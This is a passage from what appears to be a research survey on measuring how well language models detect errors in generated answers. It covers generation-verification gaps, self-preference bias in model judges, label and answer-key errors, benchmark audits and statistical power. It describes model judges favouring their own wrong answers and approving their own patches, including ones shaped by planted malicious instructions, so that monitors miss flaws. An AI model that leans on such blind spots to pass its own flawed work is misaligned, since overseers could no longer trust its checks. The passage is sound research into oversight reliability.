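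Zhou and colleagues think that when a strong generator makes an early mistake, such as missing a case, the rest of its solution stays consistent with that mistake, whereas weak generators' solutions contradict themselves. They used GPT-4.1-mini to search wrong answers for contradictions, basic errors in arithmetic or facts, and missing final answers, and it flagged fewer of these in answers from stronger generators. The result fits their explanation, but the test is partly circular, because a language model that has trouble detecting strong generators' errors will also flag fewer contradictions in their answers.

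Verification helps strong generators less because their errors are subtler. On 181 fairly easy math problems, filtering with GPT-4o cut Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5.

*Mind the Gap* contains smaller grids for the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 base models. The generation-verification gap grew with the size of the verifier when the generator was fixed, and shrank with the size of the generator when the verifier was fixed. Song and colleagues attribute the decrease to larger generators making errors that are harder to detect. They warn that one can't rely on a small verifier to improve a larger model's answers.

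These are absolute gaps, so headroom affects them too. On GSM8K, Qwen-2 1.5B answers about half the questions correctly. The larger Qwen-2 models have less headroom, so their gaps would shrink even if their errors were no subtler. Headroom has the opposite effect for Llama-2, whose GSM8K accuracy rises from near the floor to almost one half. The filter in the earlier example would gain about 5 points on the smallest Llama-2 model's answers and 10 on the largest one's. If the Llama-2 grid reflects accuracies like these, a shrinking gap is good evidence that the larger model's answers are harder to judge.

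In both families, the odds ratios calculated earlier for self-verification on GSM8K were higher for the largest model than for the smallest. Together with the grids, this suggests that as models got larger, their ability to verify answers improved somewhat faster than their errors became harder to spot.

The third grid measures critique. Saunders and colleagues had their models critique one another's summaries, and labelers decided whether each critique was helpful. The researchers counted only summaries in which a labeler had already found a flaw. Larger models wrote helpful critiques more often, but any given critic wrote fewer helpful critiques of larger models' summaries than of smaller models'. When models critiqued their own summaries, shown on the diagonal, the share of helpful critiques rose with scale, so critique improved faster than the flaws became harder to point out.

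Saunders and colleagues see no strong reason to regard this improvement as a fundamental trend, and they don't know whether it would hold under reinforcement learning. Their training data contained more critiques of answers from larger models, which may have favored the larger models on the diagonal, although they believe the effect was minimal. The trend was also less clear on the synthetic tasks. The improvement is compatible with their flat CD gap, because discrimination could have improved as much as critique.

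### Which questions count

A detection rate measured on a model's own answers covers only the questions that the model got wrong. Strong models fail mainly on hard questions, so comparing detection rates across models also means comparing different sets of questions. Suppose a verifier catches 80% of wrong answers to easy questions and 40% of wrong answers to hard ones, no matter which model wrote them. If 60% of a weak generator's wrong answers are to easy questions, the verifier catches 64% of its errors. If only 10% of a strong generator's wrong answers are to easy questions, the verifier catches 44%. The strong generator's errors seem subtler, even though the verifier catches both models' errors at the same rate on questions of equal difficulty.

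Zhou and colleagues guarded against this by using only questions that every generator answered incorrectly at least once in 64 attempts. They drew one wrong answer per question from each generator and averaged the results over eight draws. For the true positive rate, they likewise kept only questions that every generator answered correctly at least once. All the generators in a grid are therefore compared on the same questions.

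This restriction removes every question that the strongest generator always gets right, though a weak generator may make many of its errors on those questions. The grid is therefore fairly representative of the questions that strong models get wrong, but much less representative of those that weak models get wrong.

Giving every question equal weight also changes the mix of errors. A generator with a pass rate of 98% on a question has a 73% chance of failing at least once in 64 attempts, so the filter lets through many questions that the generator nearly always solves. Its one wrong answer to such a question then counts as much as its usual answer to a question it can never solve, although the second question would produce up to 64 times as many wrong answers in actual use. The figure of 17% is an average over questions, and the share of Qwen3-32B's errors that the verifier would catch in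 practice could be higher or lower. Questions with a wrong answer key also tend to pass the filter, because even the best generator seems to fail them, and this may instead explain low true negative rates.

The 2022 grid on summaries has a different filter, which keeps only summaries in which a labeler has found a flaw. In a separate experiment with longer passages, unassisted labelers found flaws in 54% of the largest model's summaries, while labelers who saw model-written critiques found them in 78%. If most of the additional criticisms were valid, the filter would have excluded close to a third of the flawed summaries, probably ones with subtler flaws than average. If labelers miss more flaws in larger models' summaries, the filter makes the upward trend in self-critique look steeper than it is.

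Saunders and colleagues also reported the share of helpful self-critiques without this filter. This share still rose with scale, even though it is biased against larger models, which have to write a critique even when their summary has no flaw to point out, as happens more often with larger models. Because the two scores have opposite biases, a rise in both is better evidence than a rise in either alone.

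### What goes wrong with fixed sets

Fixed sets avoid these selection problems but have other drawbacks. The set in the worked example would soon be too easy. The size 4 model detects 88% of the flaws in the set's answers, and the next two sizes would detect 95% and 98%. Scores on the set would then barely differ from one model to the next, even though a size 6 model would still miss about 62% of the flaws in its own answers.

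A published set of answers may also end up in the training data of later models, along with its labels. Suppose a new model judges no better than its predecessor, which detected 50% of the flaws, but has memorized the labels for a fifth of the set. Its detection rate will be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. Because newer models are often larger, this gain can look like an effect of scale. A model's own answers are newly written, so no labels for them can have been published. But the questions and the answer key can still leak, and a model that has memorized the key can easily spot a wrong answer.

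The difficulty of a fixed set depends on whose answers it contains. Qwen2.5-72B catches two in three wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only one in six from Qwen3-32B. Adding answers from current models keeps a set relevant, but scores on the new version are comparable with old ones only if the old models also judge the new answers.

### Inserted and natural errors

Many fixed sets consist of sound texts with planted errors. The main advantage is that researchers know what the errors are, so they can calculate what share of them a model found and check whether a critique names the right one. They can't calculate this share for the natural flaws in a long text, because nobody has a complete list of them.

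Saunders and colleagues had labelers write misleading summaries and record the hard-to-detect flaw they planted in each. Other labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with critiques from the model. Calculating the same rate for natural flaws would require knowing about the flaws that everyone missed.

Planted errors may be detectable in different ways from natural ones. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes errors inserted into scientific manuscripts. In one, the abstract has a "2.5× speed-up" while the results still have 2.25×. In another, accuracy falls according to the text but rises in a table. A reader can catch both by comparing two passages, without knowing whether the method works.

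Zhou and colleagues associate this sort of error with weak generators. By their account, strong generators make a mistake early and stay consistent with it, so comparing passages doesn't reveal it. A model could therefore become very good at finding planted contradictions and still miss most of its own errors. Planted errors can also be harder to find than natural ones, as those in the labelers' misleading summaries were meant to be. The direction of the bias depends on who plants the errors and what instructions they follow.

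Scoring can add a further bias. In *FLAWS* (2025), a language model inserts errors into scientific papers and five other models try to locate them. A model succeeds on a paper if any of the passages it names matches the inserted error. Naming more passages can only raise this score, much as the human check in C does not penalize a critic for bad guesses. However, a model gets no credit for finding a real mistake that was already in the paper.

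A rising score on planted errors is evidence of better verification only for errors of that kind. A more convincing test would have the same models judge planted and natural errors in the same type of text. If larger models improved by similar amounts on both, researchers could more confidently substitute planted errors for natural ones.

### Do models favor their own answers?

A model may also judge its own answers more favorably because it wrote them. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reported that models rate their own texts above texts that humans consider equally good. This self-preference was stronger in models that recognized their own writing more reliably. If larger models recognize their writing more easily, self-preference could hide an improvement in their judging.

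A strong model's answers are often better than other models' answers, so a preference for its own isn't necessarily a bias. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated bias from justified preference by using questions with known answers. They used 11 models as judges on math, multiple-choice knowledge questions and programming. Each judge compared its own response with those of seven other models, in both orders, and picked the better one or called a tie. Chen and colleagues scored the judges' accuracy only on pairs with one correct and one wrong response.

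Judges that solved more of the tasks also judged more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own response in such a pair on math, that choice was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own response was wrong and the other was correct, it still chose its own 86% of the time on math and 73% of the time on the knowledge questions. Stronger models tended to prefer their own wrong responses in this situation more often than weaker models did.

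The 96.6% figure is weaker evidence of good judging than it seems, because a judge that always picks its own response is right whenever that response is correct. By a rough calculation from the two math figures, Qwen2.5-72B had the correct response in about 96% of the pairs, so it would have scored about 96% by always choosing its own response without reading either one. Even if it chose its own response every time that response was correct, that would be 14 percentage points more often than when it was wrong.

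The 86% doesn't prove self-preference either. The model failed these questions, and a judge that mistakes a wrong answer for a correct one will favor it regardless of its source. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore added a control.

1. They take a question on which the judge's response is wrong or inferior and a reference model's response is better.
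2. They record the probability that the judge votes for its own response over the reference.
3. They replace the judge's response with a wrong or inferior one from another model and record the probability again.
4. They subtract the second probability from the first. Any surplus is a preference for the judge's own response beyond what its difficulty with the question explains.

Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. This high share is not very surprising, because a judge that votes at random would choose its own inferior response half the time, and the usual measure counts all those choices as self-preference. In a rerun of the 2024 experiments on news summaries, the surplus over the control was negative for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at around −20 percentage points.

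What remains after the control still tends to grow with model size. The table shows results for the Qwen2.5 family on MMLU, a knowledge test, and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Model | MMLU: votes for own wrong answer | MMLU: surplus (points) | MMLU: questions | MATH500: votes for own wrong answer | MATH500: surplus (points) | MATH500: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 53.9% | 2.8 | 173 | 48.1% | −1.5 | 71 |
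| 7B | 52.8% | 10.3 | 111 | 49.7% | 9.4 | 29 |
| 14B | 60.0% | 12.9 | 70 | 35.7% | −2.8 | 28 |
| 32B | 67.6% | 17.1 | 66 | 49.1% | 12.4 | 24 |
| 72B | 62.0% | 19.3 | 50 | 54.1% | 20.0 | 20 |

On MMLU, the surplus grows at every step. On MATH500 it is erratic, and the figure for the largest model is based on 20 questions, because a strong model gets few wrong. The 72B model also chose its own wrong math answer much less often here (54%) than Chen and colleagues had found (86%). Roytburg and colleagues averaged voting probabilities instead of counting verdicts, which may explain some of the difference, but the size of the effect clearly depends on how it is measured.

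The surplus could also arise if a large model's wrong answers are more convincing than those of the models that replace it in the control, because any judge would then favor them. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis with replacements that gave the same wrong answer, and again with replacements from models of similar accuracy. The results were consistent but noisier. This makes the explanation less likely, though two solutions with the same wrong answer can still differ in how convincing they are.

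A small grid can separate the two effects more directly, because a convincing error should fool other judges too. For two models, each judging its own and the other's flawed answers, let L be the log-odds of detecting a flaw, with the judge named first. Then

own-answer effect = ½ × (L₁₁ + L₂₂ − L₁₂ − L₂₁).

Comparing how well two models detect flaws in their own and each other's answers cancels out differences in the models' skill and in the subtlety of their errors. Suppose model 1 detects 18% of the flaws in its own answers and 13% of those in model 2's, while model 2 detects 20% of the flaws in its own answers and 50% of those in model 1's. The own-answer effect is about −0.5 in log-odds. Without it, models 1 and 2 would detect 27% and 29% of the flaws in their own answers, respectively. A negative effect may mean that a model favors its own writing, or that it repeats the same mistake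 when it checks the answer. Either way, the flaw goes unnoticed, so the consequence for oversight is the same.

Chen and colleagues found that judges were less likely to choose their own wrong answers when they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit from this, and the Qwen models seemed to become more biased.

### When self-preference changes a gap

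Self-preference affects some measures of the gap but not others. If a model adds the same bonus to the score of everything it writes, best-of-2 is unaffected, because the bonus doesn't change the order of the two candidates. But with a fixed-threshold filter, a bonus worth 1.0 in log-odds would reduce the share of flawed answers rejected from 50% to 27%. If the bonus grew with scale, the true negative rate on a model's own answers could therefore fall while the GD gap stayed the same.

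However, the bonus may not be uniform. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for software bugs and rate their correctness from 0 to 10, using automated tests as ground truth. In one condition, the model rated its patch in a new conversation, where the patch was presented as text from the user. In another, it wrote and rated the patch in the same response.

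AUROC was 0.99 when the model gave the rating in a new conversation, 0.92 when it did so one turn later in the same conversation, and 0.89 when it did so in the same response. The share of wrongly ordered pairs therefore rose from about 1% in the new conversation to 11% in the same response. The ranking got worse because ratings rose more for incorrect patches than for correct ones. Telling a model that it had written the text had little effect by itself. Longer reasoning did not consistently help.

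The effect was much weaker, or absent, when the researchers inserted a patch by another model or a human into the conversation as if the judge had written it. So a developer who tests a monitor on fixed examples would miss most of the problem, even if the test used the deployed system's conversation format. In one setting, where malicious instructions planted in the code had influenced the patch, models were five times as likely to approve it when they judged it as their own.

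"Own answers" can mean answers the model wrote or answers it has just given in the same conversation. Zhou and colleagues tested only the first kind, since their verifiers read every answer as text supplied by the user. So their grids may overstate how well a model would catch its own errors while still working on a task.

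## Errors in human labels and answer keys

To calculate what share of flawed answers a model catches, researchers have to know which answers are flawed. They learn this from human labels, answer keys or automated tests, all of which contain mistakes. Random mistakes mostly make gaps look smaller. Mistakes that become more common as answers improve can create a false trend or hide a real one. A model that has learned the labelers' mistakes from its training data gets credit for repeating them.

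### Random mistakes

Suppose labelers miss the flaws in a share m of the flawed answers and mark a share i of the sound answers as flawed. If a share F of all answers is really flawed, then

share marked as flawed = i + (1 − m − i)F.

If labelers' two error rates, m and i, are the same on a model's ordinary answers as on the ones its discriminator picked, the measured GD gap is the true gap times 1 − m − i. When m and i both equal e, the factor is 1 − 2e, so at e = 0.15 a gap of 10 points would be measured as 7 points. The gap keeps its sign, and if e is the same for every model, a gap that grows from one model to the next still appears to grow.

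The agreement between labelers gives a rough idea of e. Saunders and colleagues report that labelers agreed around 75% of the time when they compared two answers or two critiques. Two labelers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so if they err independently and equally often,

agreement = (1 − e)² + e².

For an agreement of 75%, the label error rate e is about 0.15 and the factor 1 − 2e is about 0.71. Detecting a gap of a given size would then take about twice as many comparisons as with perfect labels, and a perfect judge would have a measured best-of-2 win rate of 68% instead of 75%. These figures apply more to win rates, which come from comparisons, than to the share of flawless answers, which comes from yes/no labels.

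A majority vote removes most random error. If five labelers each err independently with probability e = 0.15, the majority is wrong less than 3% of the time. Saunders and colleagues used groups of five labelers as ground truth in an early experiment on whether critiques help a single labeler compare answers. Human-written critiques made labelers significantly more accurate, but the improvement from model-written critiques was too small to distinguish from noise.

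Mistakes that labelers share can't be detected from their agreement or corrected by voting. If all five labelers overlook the same omission, they agree perfectly and the majority label is wrong. A value of e calculated from agreement therefore leaves out these mistakes, which are the hardest to notice.

Constant random error can also create a trend in the relative gap, which divides the gain by the room left for improvement. If a filter removes half the errors of a model with 50% accuracy and half the errors of a model with 98% accuracy, the true relative gap is 50% for both. With e = 0.05, the measured gaps are 45% and 13%. The stronger model's gap shrinks more because most of its apparent errors are labeling mistakes that no filter can remove.

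### Flaws that labelers miss

In the 2022 experiment on assistance, unaided labelers found flaws in 54% of the largest model's summaries, while labelers who saw its critiques found them in 78%. Each assisted labeler saw up to eight critiques, sorted by the model's estimate of their helpfulness, and could adopt any of them with a click. Neither group had a time limit. Summaries received an average rating of 5.6 out of 7 without assistance and 4.9 with it. If the assisted labelers were right every time, unaided labelers missed the flaws in 31% of the flawed summaries.

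However, the critiques may have led labelers to mark some sound summaries as flawed. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge this problem and checked for it with the misleading summaries, in which labelers had planted flaws. Assistance raised the share of planted flaws found from 27% to 45%, each with a standard error of 5 points. A greater willingness to accept invalid critiques would not explain this difference, because the planted flaws were real. The writers of the misleading summaries also judged the other critiques, and considered 73% of those written without assistance valid, compared with 71% of those written with it. The number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with assistance.

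The check is reassuring but incomplete. The number of critiques rose while the valid share stayed about the same, so invalid critiques also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. A single invalid critique is enough to mark a sound summary as flawed. Every summary in the check contained a planted flaw, so the check can't show how often assisted labelers make this mistake. The estimate that unaided labelers miss 31% may therefore be too high. But it may also be too low, because labelers missed 55% of the planted flaws even with assistance.

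Labelers distort a trend across model sizes if they miss a larger share of the flaws in larger models' answers. In the example below, they miss the flaws in 10% of a small model's flawed summaries and 30% of a large model's, and they never mark a sound summary as flawed.

| | Small model | Large model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries that are really flawed | 85% | 70% | −15 points |
| Summaries marked as flawed | 76.5% | 49% | −27.5 points |
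| Constant CD gap, true value | 5.0 points | 5.0 points | 0 |
| Constant CD gap, as measured | 4.5 points | 3.5 points | −1.0 point |
| Growing CD gap, true value | 5.0 points | 6.4 points | +1.4 points |
| Growing CD gap, as measured | 4.5 points | 4.5 points | 0 |

The large model's writing seems to improve almost twice as much as it really does. A constant CD gap seems to shrink, and the gap would have to grow by more than a quarter to seem flat. The CD gap that Saunders and colleagues found to be flat on summaries could therefore really be growing, at least when they measured quality by the share of flawless answers. We don't know whether it is, because they tested assistance only on summaries by their largest model and by humans. Repeating the experiment on a small model's summaries would show whether the miss rate rises with scale.

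### Mistakes that a discriminator can learn

So far, we have assumed that labelers are equally likely to miss a flaw in the answers a judge picks and in those it rejects. This may not hold when the judge is a discriminator trained on labelers' verdicts. If labelers tend to overlook flaws in a certain kind of answer, the discriminator learns to give such answers low flaw scores, and labelers with the same tendency then miss the flaws in the answers it picks.

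Suppose half of a model's summaries are polished and half are plain, and 30% of each kind are flawless. Labelers miss the flaws in 40% of the flawed polished summaries but only 10% of the flawed plain ones. A discriminator that has learned only this bias will prefer polished summaries. In best-of-2 sampling, it picks a polished summary 75% of the time, and the share that labelers consider flawless rises from 47.5% to 52.8%. The measured GD gap is about 5 points, although the chosen summaries are no more likely to be flawless than the others.

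Habits like this raise C less than D, because a critique has to name a flaw and a plain style usually isn't one. Correct critiques can also fail to raise C. If a critique points out a real flaw that most labelers overlook, choosing the better summary because of it doesn't improve the score, since the labelers consider both summaries flawless. Shared mistakes therefore tend to raise D relative to C, which makes the CD gap larger.

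Recognizing a labeler by writing style, as in Saunders and colleagues' example, gives a valid clue to flaws if that labeler's answers really have more of them. Labelers' preference for polish, by contrast, predicts only what they will mark. Both increase the CD gap, and researchers can't distinguish these effects if all their labels come from one group of people.

Random mistakes in the training labels do less harm than systematic ones, because they average out with enough data. The researchers think their labelers' mistakes may have been mostly random, caused by occasional carelessness. They expect that when people are systematically misled, training on judgments of critiques will have a greater advantage over training on flaw labels.

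Programs supplied the labels for the synthetic tasks, so there were no human habits to learn, and the CD gap was negative on three of the four tasks. This is consistent with shared mistakes having raised the gap on summaries, but the outside check on critiques could also explain it. In the test with pairs of honest and misleading summaries, the labels came from the instructions the writers had followed, so they didn't depend on anyone's ability to spot the flaw. Flaw scores still picked the honest summary more reliably than critiques did, so shared mistakes are probably not the only reason for the positive gap on summaries.

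### Wrong answer keys

Answer keys avoid the habits of human labelers, but they can be wrong too, and a few wrong keys can have a large effect on the strongest models. Suppose 3% of the keys in a test are wrong, and a verifier really rejects 80% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones. On a question with a wrong key, a correct answer counts as wrong. A wrong answer usually still counts as wrong, because it is unlikely to match the mistake in the key. With a share w of wrong keys and a pass rate of p, the answers that count as wrong therefore consist of a share 1 − p that really are wrong and a share wp that are correct, so

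measured true negative rate = [0.80(1 − p) + 0.05wp] / [(1 − p) + wp].

The verifier is the same in every row of the table.

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Share of "wrong" answers that are correct | Measured true negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58.2% | 4% | 0.77 |
| 80% | 77.6% | 11% | 0.72 |
| 90% | 87.3% | 21% | 0.64 |
| 95% | 92.2% | 36% | 0.53 |
| 98% | 95.1% | 60% | 0.35 |

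The verifier seems to catch 77% of the errors of a model that is 60% accurate, but only 35% of the errors of a model that is 98% accurate. The stronger model makes so few real errors that they are outnumbered by correct answers marked wrong because of mistakes in the answer key. A critic would face the same problem, since 60% of the stronger model's answers that are marked wrong contain no flaw to identify.

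The best-of-2 gain is much less sensitive to wrong keys. If every answer to a question counts as wrong, the judge's choice doesn't affect the score, so the measured gain is about 97% of the true gain at every accuracy. But if the model sometimes gives the same wrong answer as the key, a good judge loses credit on that question for picking the correct answer.

Wrong answer keys might explain why verifiers seem to catch fewer errors by strong generators, as in the drop from 68% to 17% that Zhou and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers first used a program called Math-Verify to compare each math answer with the key. If the program could not parse the answer or marked it wrong, they ran three other string-matching programs. They also had GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-72B judge whether the answer was equivalent to the key. These steps reduce the risk of marking a correct answer wrong because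 of its format. They can't detect a wrong key, because each step treats the key as correct, and Zhou and colleagues don't describe any check of the keys.

The formula above doesn't apply directly to their results, because they kept only questions that every generator appeared to fail at least once and weighted these equally. Nearly all questions with wrong keys would pass this filter. If 3% of all keys were wrong and only a tenth of the other questions passed, wrong keys would make up 24% of the remaining questions. Suppose the verifier rejects 70% of answers that are actually wrong and 5% of those that are actually correct, regardless of the generator. Suppose also that, on the questions with wrong keys, a weak generator's answers are actually correct 30% of the time and a strong one's 90%. The measured true negative rate would be 65% for the weak generator and 56% for the strong one, instead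 of 70% for both.

In this example, wrong keys produce a drop of 9 points, compared with 51 in the study. Producing the whole drop would require wrong keys for about four-fifths of the remaining questions, even if the strong generator always answered those questions correctly and the weak one never did. Wrong keys may therefore explain part of the decline in error detection, but are very unlikely to explain most of it.

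Researchers could look for errors in an answer key by checking the questions where several strong models agree on a different answer. Removing all of these questions without checking them would be a mistake, because strong models sometimes share a wrong answer.

### Audits of coding and math benchmarks

Recent audits of two widely used benchmarks found error rates far above 3%. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 problems based on reported bugs and feature requests in open-source software. A model writes a change to the code, and automated tests check whether it is correct. Three software engineers had independently reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024.

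OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an older model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every issue they raised. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected working solutions over details of how someone had written them. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned.
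- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the description did not ask for. One task described a single bug, but its tests also covered two others that programmers had fixed at the same time.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

These are about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, so flawed tests could account for most of the remaining failures. If a model really solved 95% of the problems, the verifier in the answer-key example would have a measured true negative rate of 0.23.

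The audit also found that models had seen some of the problems in training. All the frontier models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for certain tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model recalled from the software's release notes when programmers had added it. A verifier that had memorized such details could reject a working solution because it lacks the parameter, and the faulty tests would count the rejection as correct.

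The 138 problems were not a random sample, so the 59.4% does not apply to the rest of the benchmark. An audit of problems that a model often failed is likely to miss tests that accept faulty code, because those tests make a problem look solved. Such tests also harm studies of verification, because a verifier that rejects the faulty code would appear to be wrong.

Switching to a newer benchmark does not guarantee better labels. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, but later audited that benchmark too and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

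FrontierMath had similar errors, even though expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its questions. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the corrected version of June 12, 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to the website systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

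An error in a problem doesn't always make its key reject correct answers, so the 42% is not the same as w in the formula. Many of the errors probably did lower scores, though. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch AI's announcement, reports that the corrections raised scores and left the ranking of models broadly similar. Even many wrong keys can leave a ranking unchanged if they lower every model's score by about the same proportion. Error detection rates are more sensitive to wrong keys, particularly on Tier 4, where GPT-6 Astra solves all but about one of 43 problems and one wrong key could account for all of its apparent errors.

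An AI-assisted audit that flags an item only when the model's answer differs from the key will miss any wrong key that matches the model's own mistake. The errors that remain after such an audit are more likely to be ones that models share, and these inflate scores for both answering and verifying.

### Corrections for an imperfect judge

When human labels are expensive and no answer key exists, researchers often use a language model to judge which answers are correct. According to Zhou and colleagues, *No Free Labels* (Krumdick and colleagues, 2025) found that a judge's performance depends strongly on whether it can answer the question itself. Without a reliable reference answer, the judge's labels will therefore tend to be worst on the questions it can't solve. Strong models' errors are concentrated on hard questions, so comparisons of error detection across model sizes may rely heavily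 on the judge's least reliable labels.

Two papers from 2026 describe how to correct a judge's labels with a small set of trusted human labels. Both start from the formula at the beginning of this section, with a judge in place of the labelers. Solving it for the share of flawed answers gives

F = (share flagged by the judge − i) / (1 − m − i).

Suppose humans label 200 answers, 60 as flawed and 140 as sound. The judge flags 48 of the flawed answers and 14 of the sound ones, so its miss rate m is 0.20 and its false-flag rate i is 0.10. It then flags 31% of 10,000 other answers. The corrected estimate of the share that are flawed is (0.31 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.20 − 0.10), or 30%.

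*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this relationship to test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. The test allows for uncertainty in m and i, which are estimated from only a few human labels. In the example, suppose the limit is 35% and the accepted risk of wrongly passing a model at that limit is 5%. The model then passes only if the judge flags less than about 30.4% of the 10,000 answers. The judge flags 31%, so the model does not pass, even though the best estimate of its failure rate is 30%.

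Researchers can use the same allowance for uncertainty to decide whether a judge is worth using. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, slightly more than the 3.2 points from the 200 human labels alone. More judge labels would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from m and i. A better judge, with m = 0.05 and i = 0.03, would reduce the standard error to 1.5 points. Feng and colleagues derive the exact conditions under which their test is more likely than one based only on the human labels to pass a reliable model. They acknowledge that a rival approach, prediction-powered inference, often has more statistical power. However, that approach doesn't model the judge's two error rates, which help researchers choose a judge.

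Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate F, m and i together by choosing the values that make all the human and judge labels most probable. They restrict m and i to ranges calculated from the human labels, which become narrower with more labels. For example, if the judge flags 16 of 20 flawed answers, their method assumes that it flags between 67% and 87% of all flawed answers. This restriction makes the estimate more stable when human labels are scarce, but biases it if the true error rates lie outside the ranges. In their experiments, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that also treat all answers as one group. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative.

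Rough bounds on the judge's error rates, without trusted labels, are much less useful. Suppose a researcher knows only that the judge flags between 67% and 87% of flawed answers and between 5% and 15% of sound ones. If it flags 31% of all answers, the true share of flawed answers could be anywhere from 22% to 42%. That range is much wider than the gaps discussed in earlier sections, which are usually a few points.

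Both corrections assume that the human labels are correct, and that the human-labeled answers and the other answers are independent samples from the same source. A study comparing models of different sizes would therefore need a separate trusted sample for each model. Suppose a judge flags 5% of every model's sound answers, but 68% of a small model's flawed answers and only 17% of a large model's. If 30% of the large model's answers are flawed, the judge flags 8.6% of that model's answers. A correction based on the small model's error rates would give an estimate of about 6% flawed.

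Measuring a GD or CD gap requires a separate trusted sample of the answers each method picks, even within one model. A discriminator picks answers it rates as sound, and a judge with similar weaknesses will miss a larger share of the flaws in those answers than in a random sample. Using the same correction for all answers would then count some of the missed flaws as an improvement in quality.

The correction also can't make the labels better than those in the trusted sample. If the people who label that sample miss 31% of the flawed answers, the corrected estimate will leave out the same flaws. Saunders and colleagues suggest studying oversight with two groups, a more knowledgeable one that provides the ground truth and a less knowledgeable one that does the ordinary labeling. Researchers could create the difference by giving the second group less time or by hiring non-experts for it. This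 would help show which flaws ordinary labelers miss, and whether they miss more as models grow.

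## Few questions, few models and uncertain trends

Even with perfect labels, a measured gap would change if researchers used different questions or sampled new answers. A gap is a difference between two scores, so a trend in a gap is a difference between differences. It contains the noise of at least four scores, while the change of interest is often only a few points. The number of models also limits how well a trend can be estimated, because a study of five models has only five data points to fit, however many questions each model answers.

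### How many questions it takes to see a change

Suppose a model with a pass rate of 0.5 answers each question twice, and a judge with a ranking accuracy of 0.75 chooses one of the answers (best-of-2). For each question, let G be the average score of the two answers and D the score of the chosen one. On half of the questions, both answers are right or both are wrong, so D equals G. On 37.5%, one answer is right and the judge picks it, so D is 50 points above G. On the other 12.5%, the judge picks the wrong answer, so D is 50 points below G. The average gap between D and G is therefore 12.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 33 points across questions.

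Only questions with unequal answers provide information about the judge. If every question has the same pass rate p, these questions make up 50% of a test at p = 0.5, 18% at p = 0.9 and 4% at p = 0.98. Sampling settings matter for the same reason. Saunders and colleagues report that other temperatures on the synthetic tasks gave win rates closer to 50% and larger error bars, but did not change the results qualitatively.

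Researchers usually plan a study so that it has an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a real change at the 5% significance level. For two models that answer separate sets of n questions,

n = 7.85 × (SD₁² + SD₂²) / (change to detect)²,

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal curve. With standard deviations of 33 points and a change of 2 points, n is about 4,300 questions per model. A change of 5 points takes about 690 and a change of 1 point about 17,000. By contrast, 55 questions are enough to detect that a single model has a gap of 12.5 points at all.

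The blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains a general rule behind this contrast. For the same amount of data, the difference between two effects has twice the standard error of their average. If the difference is also half as large as the average, detecting it takes 4² = 16 times as much data as detecting the average. A 2-point change in a 12.5-point gap is 6.25 times smaller than the gap, so detecting it takes (2 × 6.25)², or about 156, times as much data as detecting the gap.

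The study would need 4,300 questions per model even with an efficient design, in which G and D use the same two answers. If G came from a fresh answer, the standard deviation would be 70 points and the number would rise to 19,000.

For the CD gap, the number of questions needed depends on how often the flaw scores and critiques misrank the same pairs. Suppose flaw scores rank 80% of unequal pairs correctly and critiques rank 70% correctly, which gives a CD gap of 5 points at p = 0.5. If their mistakes are independent, detecting a change of 2 points takes about 7,400 questions per model. If the flaw scores misrank only pairs that the critiques also misrank, it takes about 1,900. Both figures assume that D and C choose from the same pair of answers.

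### Using the same questions and more answers

Miller describes the standard way to compare two models on one test. Instead of comparing two averages, researchers subtract one model's score from the other's on every question and calculate the standard error from those differences. Questions that are hard for both models then lower both scores without adding noise to the comparison. His sample-size formula separates the noise that pairing can reduce from the noise that it can't:

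n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ₁²/K₁ + σ₂²/K₂) / (change to detect)².

Here ω² is the variance, across questions, of the true difference between the models. Each σ² is the noise from sampling one model's answers, and K is the number of answers per question. Miller calculates that a test needs 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 points between two models whose scores correlate at 0.5 and contain no sampling noise. He uses a variance of 1/9, but his formula for paired differences gives 1/12, so about 730 questions would be enough.

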